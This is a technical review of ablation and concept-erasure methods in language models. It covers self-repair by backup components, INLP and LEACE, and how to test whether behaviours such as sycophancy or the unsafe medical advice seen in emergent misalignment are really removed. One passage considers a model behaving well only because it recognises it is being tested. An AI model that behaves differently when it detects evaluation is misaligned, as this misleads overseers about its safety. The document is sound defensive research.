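Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Perturbation Probing* ablated 20 MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-2B by setting their output weights to zero. Before the ablation, the model gave in to the user in 36.7% of 30 multi-turn conversations, and afterwards it gave in in none of them. With a sample this small, a true rate of up to about 10% could still produce no cases.

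The ablation also made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a single message, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. Doubling the output of 10 of the neurons raised the rate of factual corrections from 52% to 88% on 200 questions. The researchers describe the neurons as a circuit for second-guessing. If that is right, the ablation made the model less inclined to reconsider anything, not just less sycophantic. This helps when the user is wrong in a long argument, but hurts when the model should challenge the user's first message.

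The measured behaviour disappeared, so the study did not have to explain how it survived ablation. One of its tests still bears on whether neurons compensate for each other. The researchers ablated 105 pairs of neurons in four models and compared the effect of ablating each pair with the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron separately. In Qwen3-4B, the joint effect differed from the sum by about 2% on average. For the name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the joint effect was more than twice the sum.

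The 2% figure suggests that these neurons do not compensate for one another's loss. Most of this independence arises because neurons in the same layer receive the same input at the same time and cannot affect one another. Pairs in different layers interacted more. The test also cannot rule out compensation by a third component. If a later head made up for half of every loss, the effect of ablating each pair would still equal the sum of the separate effects.

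### Replacing heads in models that give bad medical advice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One researcher ran an exploratory experiment on versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Both models came from a public collection built to study emergent misalignment.

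The researcher ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompt and overwrote selected outputs in the fine-tuned model with those from the original, without deleting anything. The candidates for overwriting in Qwen2.5 were its 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. The search kept those that moved the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice questions without harming its performance on science questions. It then added them one at a time, testing the whole set at each step, and ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model judged the responses to 36 new medical questions, with the method that produced each response hidden.

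| Qwen2.5 model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Replacing the heads almost restored the original behaviour, while removing a single direction left half of the answers unsafe. In Llama-3.1, replacing 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The researcher got this result only after loosening a limit on how far the science scores could move. The method had seemed to fail under the earlier limit, which was tuned on Qwen2.5.

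Logit margins were a misleading guide to written answers here too. When the researcher added the harmful direction to the original Qwen2.5 model, its average margin for safe over unsafe multiple-choice answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe and only 2 were unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same size left 12 safe and 1 unsafe, so much of the change probably came from disturbing the model rather than from the harmful direction in particular.

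The success with 17 heads does not show that ablating them would work, because this method replaces their signal with a good one, whereas ordinary ablation only removes it. Each pasted output depends on all the earlier computation in the original model, including that of MLP layers that the fine-tuning had changed in the other model. The pasted outputs may therefore have carried a safe answer that the original model had already partly computed, and later components could have passed it on without any need for repair.

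The researcher suggests that fine-tuning left the safe behaviour in place but outweighed it, so restoring a few heads was enough to bring it back. No measurement of the other components supports this yet. The unsafe answers that remained after one direction was removed could have come from parallel routes outside that direction or from components that responded to its loss. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded only the answers. A direct test of self-repair would mean-ablate the same 17 heads, without pasting in anything from the original model, and check whether later components then contribute more to the unsafe answer.

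## Why erasing one direction can leave the information in place

When a researcher removed one direction from a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, half of its answers were still unsafe. Directional ablation can fail to remove a behaviour fully for two reasons. The ablated layer may hold the same information along other directions that the ablation doesn't remove. Or the ablation may clear the information from one layer, but later layers then write it back.

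### Removing one of two coordinates

Directional ablation replaces an activation $h$ with $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$, where $v$ is a unit vector. A component that reads only along $v$ then receives zero, but the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and a model represented two harmful requests, A and B, and a harmless one, C, as follows.

| Request | Before ablation | First coordinate removed | Difference between averages removed |
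|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (11, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, −4) |
| B (harmful) | (5, 10) | (0, 10) | (−3, 4) |
| C (harmless) | (−8, −6) | (0, −6) | (0, 0) |

Both coordinates are positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless one, so either is enough to tell them apart. Ablating the first coordinate, with $v = (1, 0)$, leaves the second unchanged, so the sign of the second still distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless one.

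The effect on behaviour depends on which coordinate the later layers read. If they read the first, the behaviour may disappear even though the information is still there. If they read the second, the behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never depended on recognising harmful requests.

### Retraining the probe

Researchers often choose $v$ with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. They ablate the direction the probe uses and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the ablation removes the property at all by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

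Most of the experiments used small four-layer networks of five types: a transformer and four recurrent networks (Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU), which carry a running state from token to token. Jiang trained four networks of each type on each of three tasks, making 60 in total. The parity task is to track whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. The permutation task is to combine a series of reorderings of three objects, and the bracket task is to track how many brackets are currently open.

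After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of the 60 networks. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. A probe uses several directions when a task has more than two answers, but removing all of them did not erase the property either.

The transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on the bracket task when the probe's direction was erased. On the other two tasks, the loss was at most 5%. The property was still readable in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it, although a large loss is usually taken to mean that it does and a small loss that it doesn't. The sizes of these losses are less certain than the probe results, because an appendix lists larger ones, including 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity.

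### Removing directions until a probe fails

To find out what the networks needed, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove gender bias from word vectors. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. For a property with two values, each round yields one direction $w_i$, perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the full removal is

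$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h \cdot w_i)\,w_i.$$

INLP finds directions that people would miss. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions that earlier researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between "she" and "he", a classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions found by INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%.

The table gives some of Jiang's results with INLP. Each loss is a share of the accuracy that the network had above chance. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the task.

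| Task and network | Directions removed (average) | Loss with INLP directions | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 71.3% | 2.4% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 88.6% | 1.3% |

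Networks that had barely changed after losing one direction now lost most of their ability. So the earlier null results occurred because the ablation had left usable copies of the information in place.

However, the random directions are a weak control, because Jiang matched their number but not the variance of the activations along them. That variance was usually tens of times larger along a probe's direction than along a random one. Removing 96 of a layer's 128 dimensions may also destroy more than the intended property.

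In the pretrained models, a probe could often still recover the answer after Jiang had erased 256 directions, the limit for each run. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. These models' layers have at least 768 dimensions, which leaves more room for copies, and a large modern model's layers have thousands.

In one run of the small Mamba, by contrast, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network may have used information about parity that no linear probe could read, though a single run is weak evidence.

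### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP needs many rounds because each classifier's direction captures only part of the difference between the groups. A simpler goal is to make the average activation the same for every value of the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is necessary and sufficient to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the concept from the activations.

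The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. The error measures normally used in training are convex, so variation in scores within a group can't reduce the expected error. The expected error is therefore at least as high as if every activation equaled its group's average. If the groups have the same average, the classifier can do no better than by giving every activation the same score.

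The last column of the first table illustrates this condition. The harmful requests average (8, 6) and the harmless request is at (−8, −6), so the difference between the averages points along $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Removing that direction moves both averages to (0, 0). C is then midway between A and B, so no straight line can put both harmful requests on one side and C on the other. A line could still separate A from B and C, because the guarantee covers expected error, not every individual case.

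LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Like directional ablation, it subtracts a multiple of a single vector. It differs in using the covariances to decide how much to subtract.

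Removing a single direction can therefore stop every linear probe for a two-valued concept if it is the right direction, whereas Jiang's result applies to the direction that a trained probe happens to use. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference between averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other word vectors less. The difference in unintended damage can be large. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not fully erase them, while LEACE removed 17.

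The edit has to remove the direction completely. If it only halves a coordinate, a retrained reader can double its weight on that coordinate and recover the original score. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this kind of recovery for a class of edits that shrink activations.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages, and only the population as a whole. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to image models' activations for chest X-rays to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, an edit might equalise the average activations for harmful and harmless requests overall but leave the two easy to separate among requests about chemistry.

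This weakness probably explains a result in *LEACE*. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Gender was no longer linearly readable across all the biographies, but some trace of it evidently remained within professions.

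### Why a nonlinear reader may succeed

A nonlinear classifier can use more than the averages. In the last column of the first table, A and B are both 5 units from the centre and C is at the centre, so distance from the centre is enough to separate harmful from harmless. A transformer's MLP layer could compute this distance with two neurons, one responding to points on A's side and the other to points on B's side. It could then write the sum of their outputs back along the direction that the developer removed.

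Real word vectors contain such traces. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender bias from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the resulting vectors still reached 85.0%. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so a developer who tries only one kind may wrongly conclude that the information is gone.

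The LEACE paper doubts that a general solution exists. In the worst case, activations could encode a concept as a cipher does, and no practical method could find it. This possibility is no reason to expect such encodings in ordinary language models. A more realistic concern is that later layers perform nonlinear computations, so they may still use information that a linear test of an earlier layer misses.

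### Later layers can write it back

Removing a direction at one layer does not stop later layers from writing along it. Right after the removal, the residual stream contains nothing along $v$. At a later layer $m$, it contains whatever the components in between have added:

$$h_m \cdot v = \sum_{j} c_j \cdot v,$$

where $c_j$ is the output of component $j$. These components may work from other directions, from nonlinear traces, or from tokens at which the removal missed the information. If they write just as much along $v$ in the intact model, they are a parallel route and have not repaired anything.

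*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found such a return in Pythia-70M, a small model that could recite certain training texts. The researchers trained a probe to detect a signature of memorised text, then removed the probe's direction at the fourth layer. The gap that the probe measured fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but partly recovered by the sixth. The researchers therefore constrained several layers during training instead.

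The model also kept reciting the texts. Its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, so a typical token became at most about 11% less likely. The return of the signature can hardly explain the continued recitation, because the text had barely become less likely before the signature returned. The researchers conclude that the direction that reveals memorisation is largely separate from the ones that produce recall. A developer who ablates a direction because it predicts a harmful behaviour could likewise leave the directions that produce the behaviour in place.

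Erased information can return within one layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase the spatial extent of the observed objects from a model's activations. After the next attention layer, a probe could explain 90.9% of the variance in spatial extent, compared with 91.2% in the intact model. By the end of the encoder, the erasure had lowered the probe's score for spatial extent by 0.023 and its score for redshift, which the researchers had not tried to erase, by 0.054. The model was not a language model, but its layers also add to a residual stream.

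*LEACE* proposes a remedy called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer, in order. It computes the eraser for one layer, applies it, runs the altered activations through the next layer, and computes the next eraser from the result. Computing all the erasers from the intact model would be simpler but may fail, because each removal changes the activations in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models. In Llama-7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also guarantees linear erasure raised it to 3.24. Both methods removed the same concept, so much of the older method's extra damage presumably came from destroying other information. Jiang's large losses with INLP may have the same explanation. Belrose and colleagues had not yet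 tried scrubbing narrower concepts, and they asked for tests of whether scrubbing changes behaviour as intended.

### Removing a direction at all 80 layers

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed a direction at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and measured the effect on behaviour. The prompts asked for mildly objectionable content in ordinary situations, such as a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of 100 prompts, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. This behaviour is not harmful, but it is freely written text from a much larger model than Jiang's.

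Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half. In one half, he took the average activation at layer 40 for prompts that led to clarifying questions and subtracted the average for the other prompts. He removed the resulting direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could restore it if he removed it at only one, and tested the model on the other half. He then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. Six language models judged the answers.

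| Test half | No ablation | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Across both halves, the number of clarifying questions fell from 44 to 14. Removing the direction everywhere also removes whatever backup heads or later components write along it, so the 14 remaining questions must have relied on something outside that direction.

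Some of that may be estimation error, since the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If the model's signal lay exactly along the second direction, a component that reads along that direction would still receive $1 - 0.82^2$, or about a third, of its usual signal after the first was removed. The model may also represent the behaviour along several directions. Retraining a probe on the ablated activations would have shown whether the distinction was still readable, but Jalal-Kamali measured only the answers.

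Subtracting the direction reduced clarifying questions more than ablating it did. At the strongest setting, Jalal-Kamali subtracted a vector about as long as the residual stream at layer 40, and the model asked no clarifying questions on the first half of the test, compared with nine after ablation. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, a strong subtraction goes past zero towards the opposite signal, which can outweigh what other directions contribute. The behaviour may then disappear from the answers even though the model still represents it.

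### One feature spread over several directions

Many researchers now take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Ablating one harmful feature can leave part of a concept in place, even though it seems more precise than ablating a whole head. This is because the autoencoder often splits what people would call one concept into several features, each active on only some of the relevant texts.

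Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, ran into this problem with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. They wanted to know which features make it speak as an assistant, a role-play character or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They did not publish numbers for this check.

Danilov and colleagues suggest two reasons why information can remain after one direction is erased, though they did not test either directly. The first is that a concept is split into several features, about 2.5 on average, which they assume based on measurements of other autoencoders. If the features divide the texts evenly, each is active on only 40% of the texts, and ablating one cannot affect the other 60%. The second is that the model holds the same information at several tokens, so it can recover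 from one token what an ablation removed at another.

They therefore studied the features by adding or subtracting them at high strength, which produces visible effects even when other features carry the same information. This shows what a feature can make the model do. But adding a feature does not show whether the model can produce a behaviour without it, which a developer who wants to remove that behaviour needs to know.

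## How to find backups and test whether a removal is complete

When a model has two routes to the same behaviour, ablating a component and seeing what changes gives the wrong answer about whether the model can produce the behaviour without that component. Suppose the behaviour has strength 1 whenever route A or route B works.

| Routes ablated | Strength of the behaviour | Effect of the ablation |
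|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who ablates one route at a time gives each a score of 0 and concludes that neither matters, although together they produce the whole behaviour. The difference between the joint effect and the separate effects is the interaction of the two routes:

$$I_{AB} = \text{effect}(A, B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1.$$

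The name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small are a milder case of the same interaction.

The table does not show whether B already carried the behaviour in the intact model (a parallel route) or took over only when A failed (a backup). A developer would have to remove B in either case, but a search that finds one kind may miss the other.

Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical, so researchers need a way to narrow the search. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form more than half a million pairs.

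### Measuring each component twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues developed, starts from a main circuit $S$ that researchers have already found. It measures the effect of ablating every other component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already ablated. The score is the growth in that effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{intact}).$$

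The score is close to zero if ablating a component has little effect either time, as with an irrelevant component, or about the same effect both times. A backup gets a high score because ablating it has a much larger effect once the main circuit is gone.

The effect $\mathcal{E}$ covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to specify the right answer. If an ablation lowers the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token probability $p_i$, then

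$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Subtracting the average $\bar v$ removes any change that affects all logits equally, since such a change leaves the probabilities as they were.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An ablation that changes their margin by $d$ logits has an effect of $0.09d^2$. If ablating a head moves the margin by 0.2 logits in the intact model and by 1 logit after the main circuit is gone, the effects are 0.0036 and 0.09. The head's score is the difference, 0.0864.

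Because the formula squares the changes, the score doesn't reflect their direction. A component that suppresses the behaviour more strongly after the ablation would also get a high score, so a developer who uses the score to choose what to remove should check whether each component promotes or suppresses the behaviour.

### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can be sure of finding a backup. Their proof constructs a model whose support for an answer has strength

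$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

Here $q$ is 1 while the main circuit works and 0 after it is ablated, and $b$ is a backup's activation, which is normally 1. The model also contains another component, which has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the answer.

When $q = 1$, the strength is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Neither ablation nor gradients can then distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component, because ablating either one has no effect and both gradients are zero. When $q = 0$, the strength equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

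The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup and measurements of one component at a time, but real backups can leave other traces. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could find most of the backups in the intact model by looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name-movers. Looking for heads that attend to the correct name worked better, but this requires knowing in advance what the backups do.

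### How well the method works

Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods find the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small by using each method's scores to rank 141 heads. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard method that scores each head in the intact model reached 0.665. Conditional co-ablation compares measurements of the heads before and after the main circuit is removed. The measurements before removal gave 0.603 on their own and those after removal gave 0.758, so just over half of the improvement from 0.603 to 0.941 came from comparing the two.

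A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still miss backups. Four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. A developer who ablated the top eight heads would therefore have left half of the known backups in place. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when the effect in the intact model is close to zero, as it would be for a fully dormant backup.

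The method also depends on the circuit researchers supply. One name-mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name-movers lowered the result to 0.74. When in doubt, starting from a small, well-established circuit therefore seems better than starting from a large one that may contain mistakes.

To check whether the scores just reflect general damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Ablating these groups instead gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so the growth depends on which circuit is ablated.

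The search takes little compute for a method that runs every ablation. Each candidate needs two runs over the prompts, and all candidates share two reference runs, for a total of 284 runs on GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the search took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing each candidate with each name-mover separately would have taken about twice as many runs and missed interactions among three or more heads.

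Evidence from other models is more limited, because nobody has labelled their backups. Gong and colleagues tested how well eight models repeat random token sequences. The models had 160 million to 8 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads that the method selected. This lowered performance 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as ablating the same four with ten random heads.

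However, at least one simpler method did more damage in four of the eight models, and a gradient-based method did slightly better on average. Extra damage doesn't show that the selected heads were backups, since they could have been parallel routes or heads used in many tasks.

Gong and colleagues separately tested how well the scores matched the repair each head provided. After ablating circuits with four different roles in GPT-2 small, they froze one head at a time and recorded how much performance fell. Scores and repair were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score can help in choosing which heads to examine, but it is a poor predictor of how much each one repairs.

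### Searching again after each removal

Researchers can also run an ordinary search, silence what it finds and search again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* to find neurons that make vision-language models refuse harmful requests.

The researchers searched for neurons in up to three rounds. In each round, they used probes to narrow about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model was to begin a refusal. They confirmed a neuron only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons after a statistical correction for testing many candidates. Before the next round, they fixed all confirmed neurons at their harmless averages, trained new probes and drew new controls.

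Depending on the model, the first round of the search found between 38% and 78% of the neurons eventually found. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In GLM-4.1V, they found 40, 1 and 10, so a search may be incomplete even after a round that finds almost nothing.

Li and colleagues treat the neurons found in later rounds as backups that the stronger neurons had hidden. That is plausible, but each round also used a new candidate list and a new threshold. A neuron that narrowly missed the first threshold could pass the second even if its effect had not grown. Measuring the same neuron before and after the silencing, as conditional co-ablation does, would show whether its effect had grown.

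A more basic weakness of repeated searching is that it can fail in the first round. In the two-route example, if A and B each have a single-ablation effect of zero, the first round finds neither, so there is nothing to ablate before the second. Conditional co-ablation would also fail here, because it needs a main circuit to start from.

### Restoring components instead of removing them

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing components in both directions. An ordinary ablation starts with a prompt that produces the behaviour and replaces one signal with its value on an altered prompt. The reverse test starts with the altered prompt and restores one signal to its value on the original prompt.

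Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which signals can combine. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. For two equal inputs, the tests give these results:

| Combination | Remove one input from the original run | Restore one input in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | Behaviour returns |
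| ADDER | Half the behaviour disappears | Half the behaviour returns |

Removal misses the inputs to an OR gate, but restoration finds both. Researchers can therefore sort connections by running a full circuit search with each method. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or additive connections will end up in the wrong group.

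Chen and colleagues also show why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still be a poor guide to removing it. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, and a search that favours small circuits will drop the rest. If a developer then ablates this circuit, the model can still produce the behaviour through the inputs that the search dropped. To disable the behaviour, the developer has to remove every input to an OR gate, but removing one input to an AND gate is enough.

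Real components are rarely such clean gates. Restoration may also miss a backup whose output changes only when the main circuit fails, because the signal restored from the original run is the backup's inactive output, which may carry little of the answer. Restoration is therefore best for finding parallel routes, while conditional co-ablation is better for finding backups of a known circuit.

### A search that found no backup circuit

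Some searches find no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose whether the next word names a person or a thing. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They tested GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

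Their score $m$ is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns. To evaluate a circuit, they copied the signals on its connections from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run and measured how much of the difference this restored:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{copied}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}.$$

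In each model, they took the smallest circuit they found that restored at least 85% of the difference. They then deleted its connections and searched for another circuit among the remaining connections. The best replacement restored at most 0.04%. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement restored at most 5.6%.

This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that the same search could find. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that would appear with different data or a different measure of success. Their measure also relies on restoring signals, apparently from the intact model, so it could miss backups that are inactive in that model.

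The deleted connections may also have included a bottleneck. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Without that information, later components could not choose the right kind of noun, even if several of them could normally do so. A bottleneck would be a convenient place to stop a harmful behaviour, but a connection this early in the model probably serves many other tasks too.

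### Testing a claim of removal

These studies suggest a sequence of tests for a developer who claims to have removed a harmful behaviour. The developer should first test for the behaviour itself, using prompts that reliably produced it before the ablation. The prompts should vary in wording, format and language, and judges should assess the content of each answer rather than search for fixed phrases.

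The number of attempts limits how strongly a test can support the claim that a removal is complete. If none of $n$ independent attempts produces the behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate $p$ is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is roughly $3/n$. Three hundred attempts without the behaviour are therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

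Even if no answer shows the harmful behaviour, the developer should check whether other components have become more important. They can compare each component's direct effect and ablation effect on the same prompts before and after the removal. If a component that supports the behaviour has a larger effect after the removal, it may restore the behaviour on other prompts, even if its contribution is too small to do so on these.

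The developer would then ablate the components that grew, together with the original circuit. If the behaviour becomes weaker still, the first removal was incomplete. The developer should then search again, treating the enlarged set as the main circuit, because removing it may bring out further backups. Each extra round of conditional co-ablation takes about half as much computation as the first, since the measurements on the intact model can be reused. If the behaviour persists but no component stands out, the developer can use a restoration test to look for parallel routes.

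Every joint ablation needs matched controls, because removing enough of a model will damage almost anything it does. Random components from anywhere in the model are a weak control because many of them hardly matter. Punzo and colleagues instead compared their 20 most important connections with other groups of 20 high-ranking connections. Ablating the top 20 left at most 5.6% of the behaviour by their measure, while the most damaging alternative still left at least 58%. In a search for backups, the controls should also match the selected components in layer and in how much they mattered before the ablation.

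The final tests should use inputs that played no part in choosing the components, and new wording of the same kind of input may not be enough. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the type of noun the model had to choose, the animacy circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%. The full models still scored between 84% and 94%, so other parts of them must have handled the new cases. Ablating only the original circuit might likewise leave a harmful behaviour working on another kind of request. The search for growing components also needs new inputs, because different components may respond to them.

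The test also has to measure side effects, because a model that no longer works will pass most tests of harmful behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers together with the eight heads that a gradient-based method ranked highest. The model then preferred the correct name on 18% of prompts, far worse than guessing. When they ablated the name-movers with the eight documented backups instead, the figure was 71%.

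The greater damage from the gradient-based choice doesn't show that it was the better removal, because it also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much, measured by KL divergence. A result so far below guessing also suggests that the ablation pushed the model towards the wrong name instead of only removing its ability to find the right one.

### What it costs to remove more

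Each round of joint ablation makes the removal more thorough but risks damaging abilities the developer wants to keep, because those abilities may depend on the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers.

Ablating only the components that are unique to one task doesn't reliably avoid this. Li and Subramani found that, for most tasks, removing the unique components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, as removing the components unique to its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Some behaviours may therefore allow a fairly clean removal, but a developer can't assume this without testing.

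Ablating single neurons is more selective, but the list of neurons to remove would probably grow with each new kind of prompt. Removing more also makes the next search harder to interpret, because it pushes the model further from the states that occurred in training. A component may then respond to this general disruption instead of to the loss of the circuit.

A developer could stop when ablating the next group of components weakens the harmful behaviour no more than ablating matched controls does, or when the loss of useful abilities becomes unacceptable. Only the first result is evidence that the removal may be complete. If the developer has to stop because of side effects while still finding components that support the behaviour, ablation has reduced the behaviour without removing it.

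### When suppressing a representation changes nothing

Safety assessments can also use ablation to find out why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a developer worries that a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The developer can suppress the model's representation of being in a test and run the assessment again. If the model still behaves well, its good behaviour may not have depended on recognising the test, but it is also possible that the suppression was incomplete.

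If suppressing a representation leaves a behaviour unchanged, the representation may have had no influence on it, or other components may have made up for the loss through self-repair. The proof by Gong and colleagues describes the worst case, in which the backup looks irrelevant until the suppression. They caution that self-repair can lead researchers to claim falsely that they have located or removed a behaviour.

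A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the experiment, that the behaviour depends on the representation. Let $r$ be the chance that the behaviour stays the same after suppression even though it does depend on it. If a behaviour that doesn't depend on the representation never changes, then

$$P(\text{depends} \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1 - \pi}.$$

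Starting from even odds, the chance that the behaviour depends on the representation is 9% if $r$ is 0.1 and 38% if $r$ is 0.6. Nobody knows the right value for a typical safety assessment. Self-repair raises $r$, but other things can also raise it. The suppression may have left the information in other directions, which a newly trained probe could reveal, or the assessment may be too insensitive to detect a change.

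A change in behaviour is usually more informative than no change. If suppressing the representation makes the model behave worse, and suppressing random directions of similar strength does not, the representation probably played a part. The absence of a change is more convincing if the same suppression alters another behaviour known to depend on the representation, which shows that the intervention works. The developer should also look for components whose influence grew during the suppression and repeat the assessment with those ablated too. If the model then starts to behave badly, and matched controls have no such effect, the first result was misleading.

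## Relearning after removal, and training methods that make removal last

Even if a developer ablates a circuit and all its backups, the behaviour can return when someone trains the model further. Unlike self-repair, this relearning needs training data, but components that survive an ablation can make it much faster.

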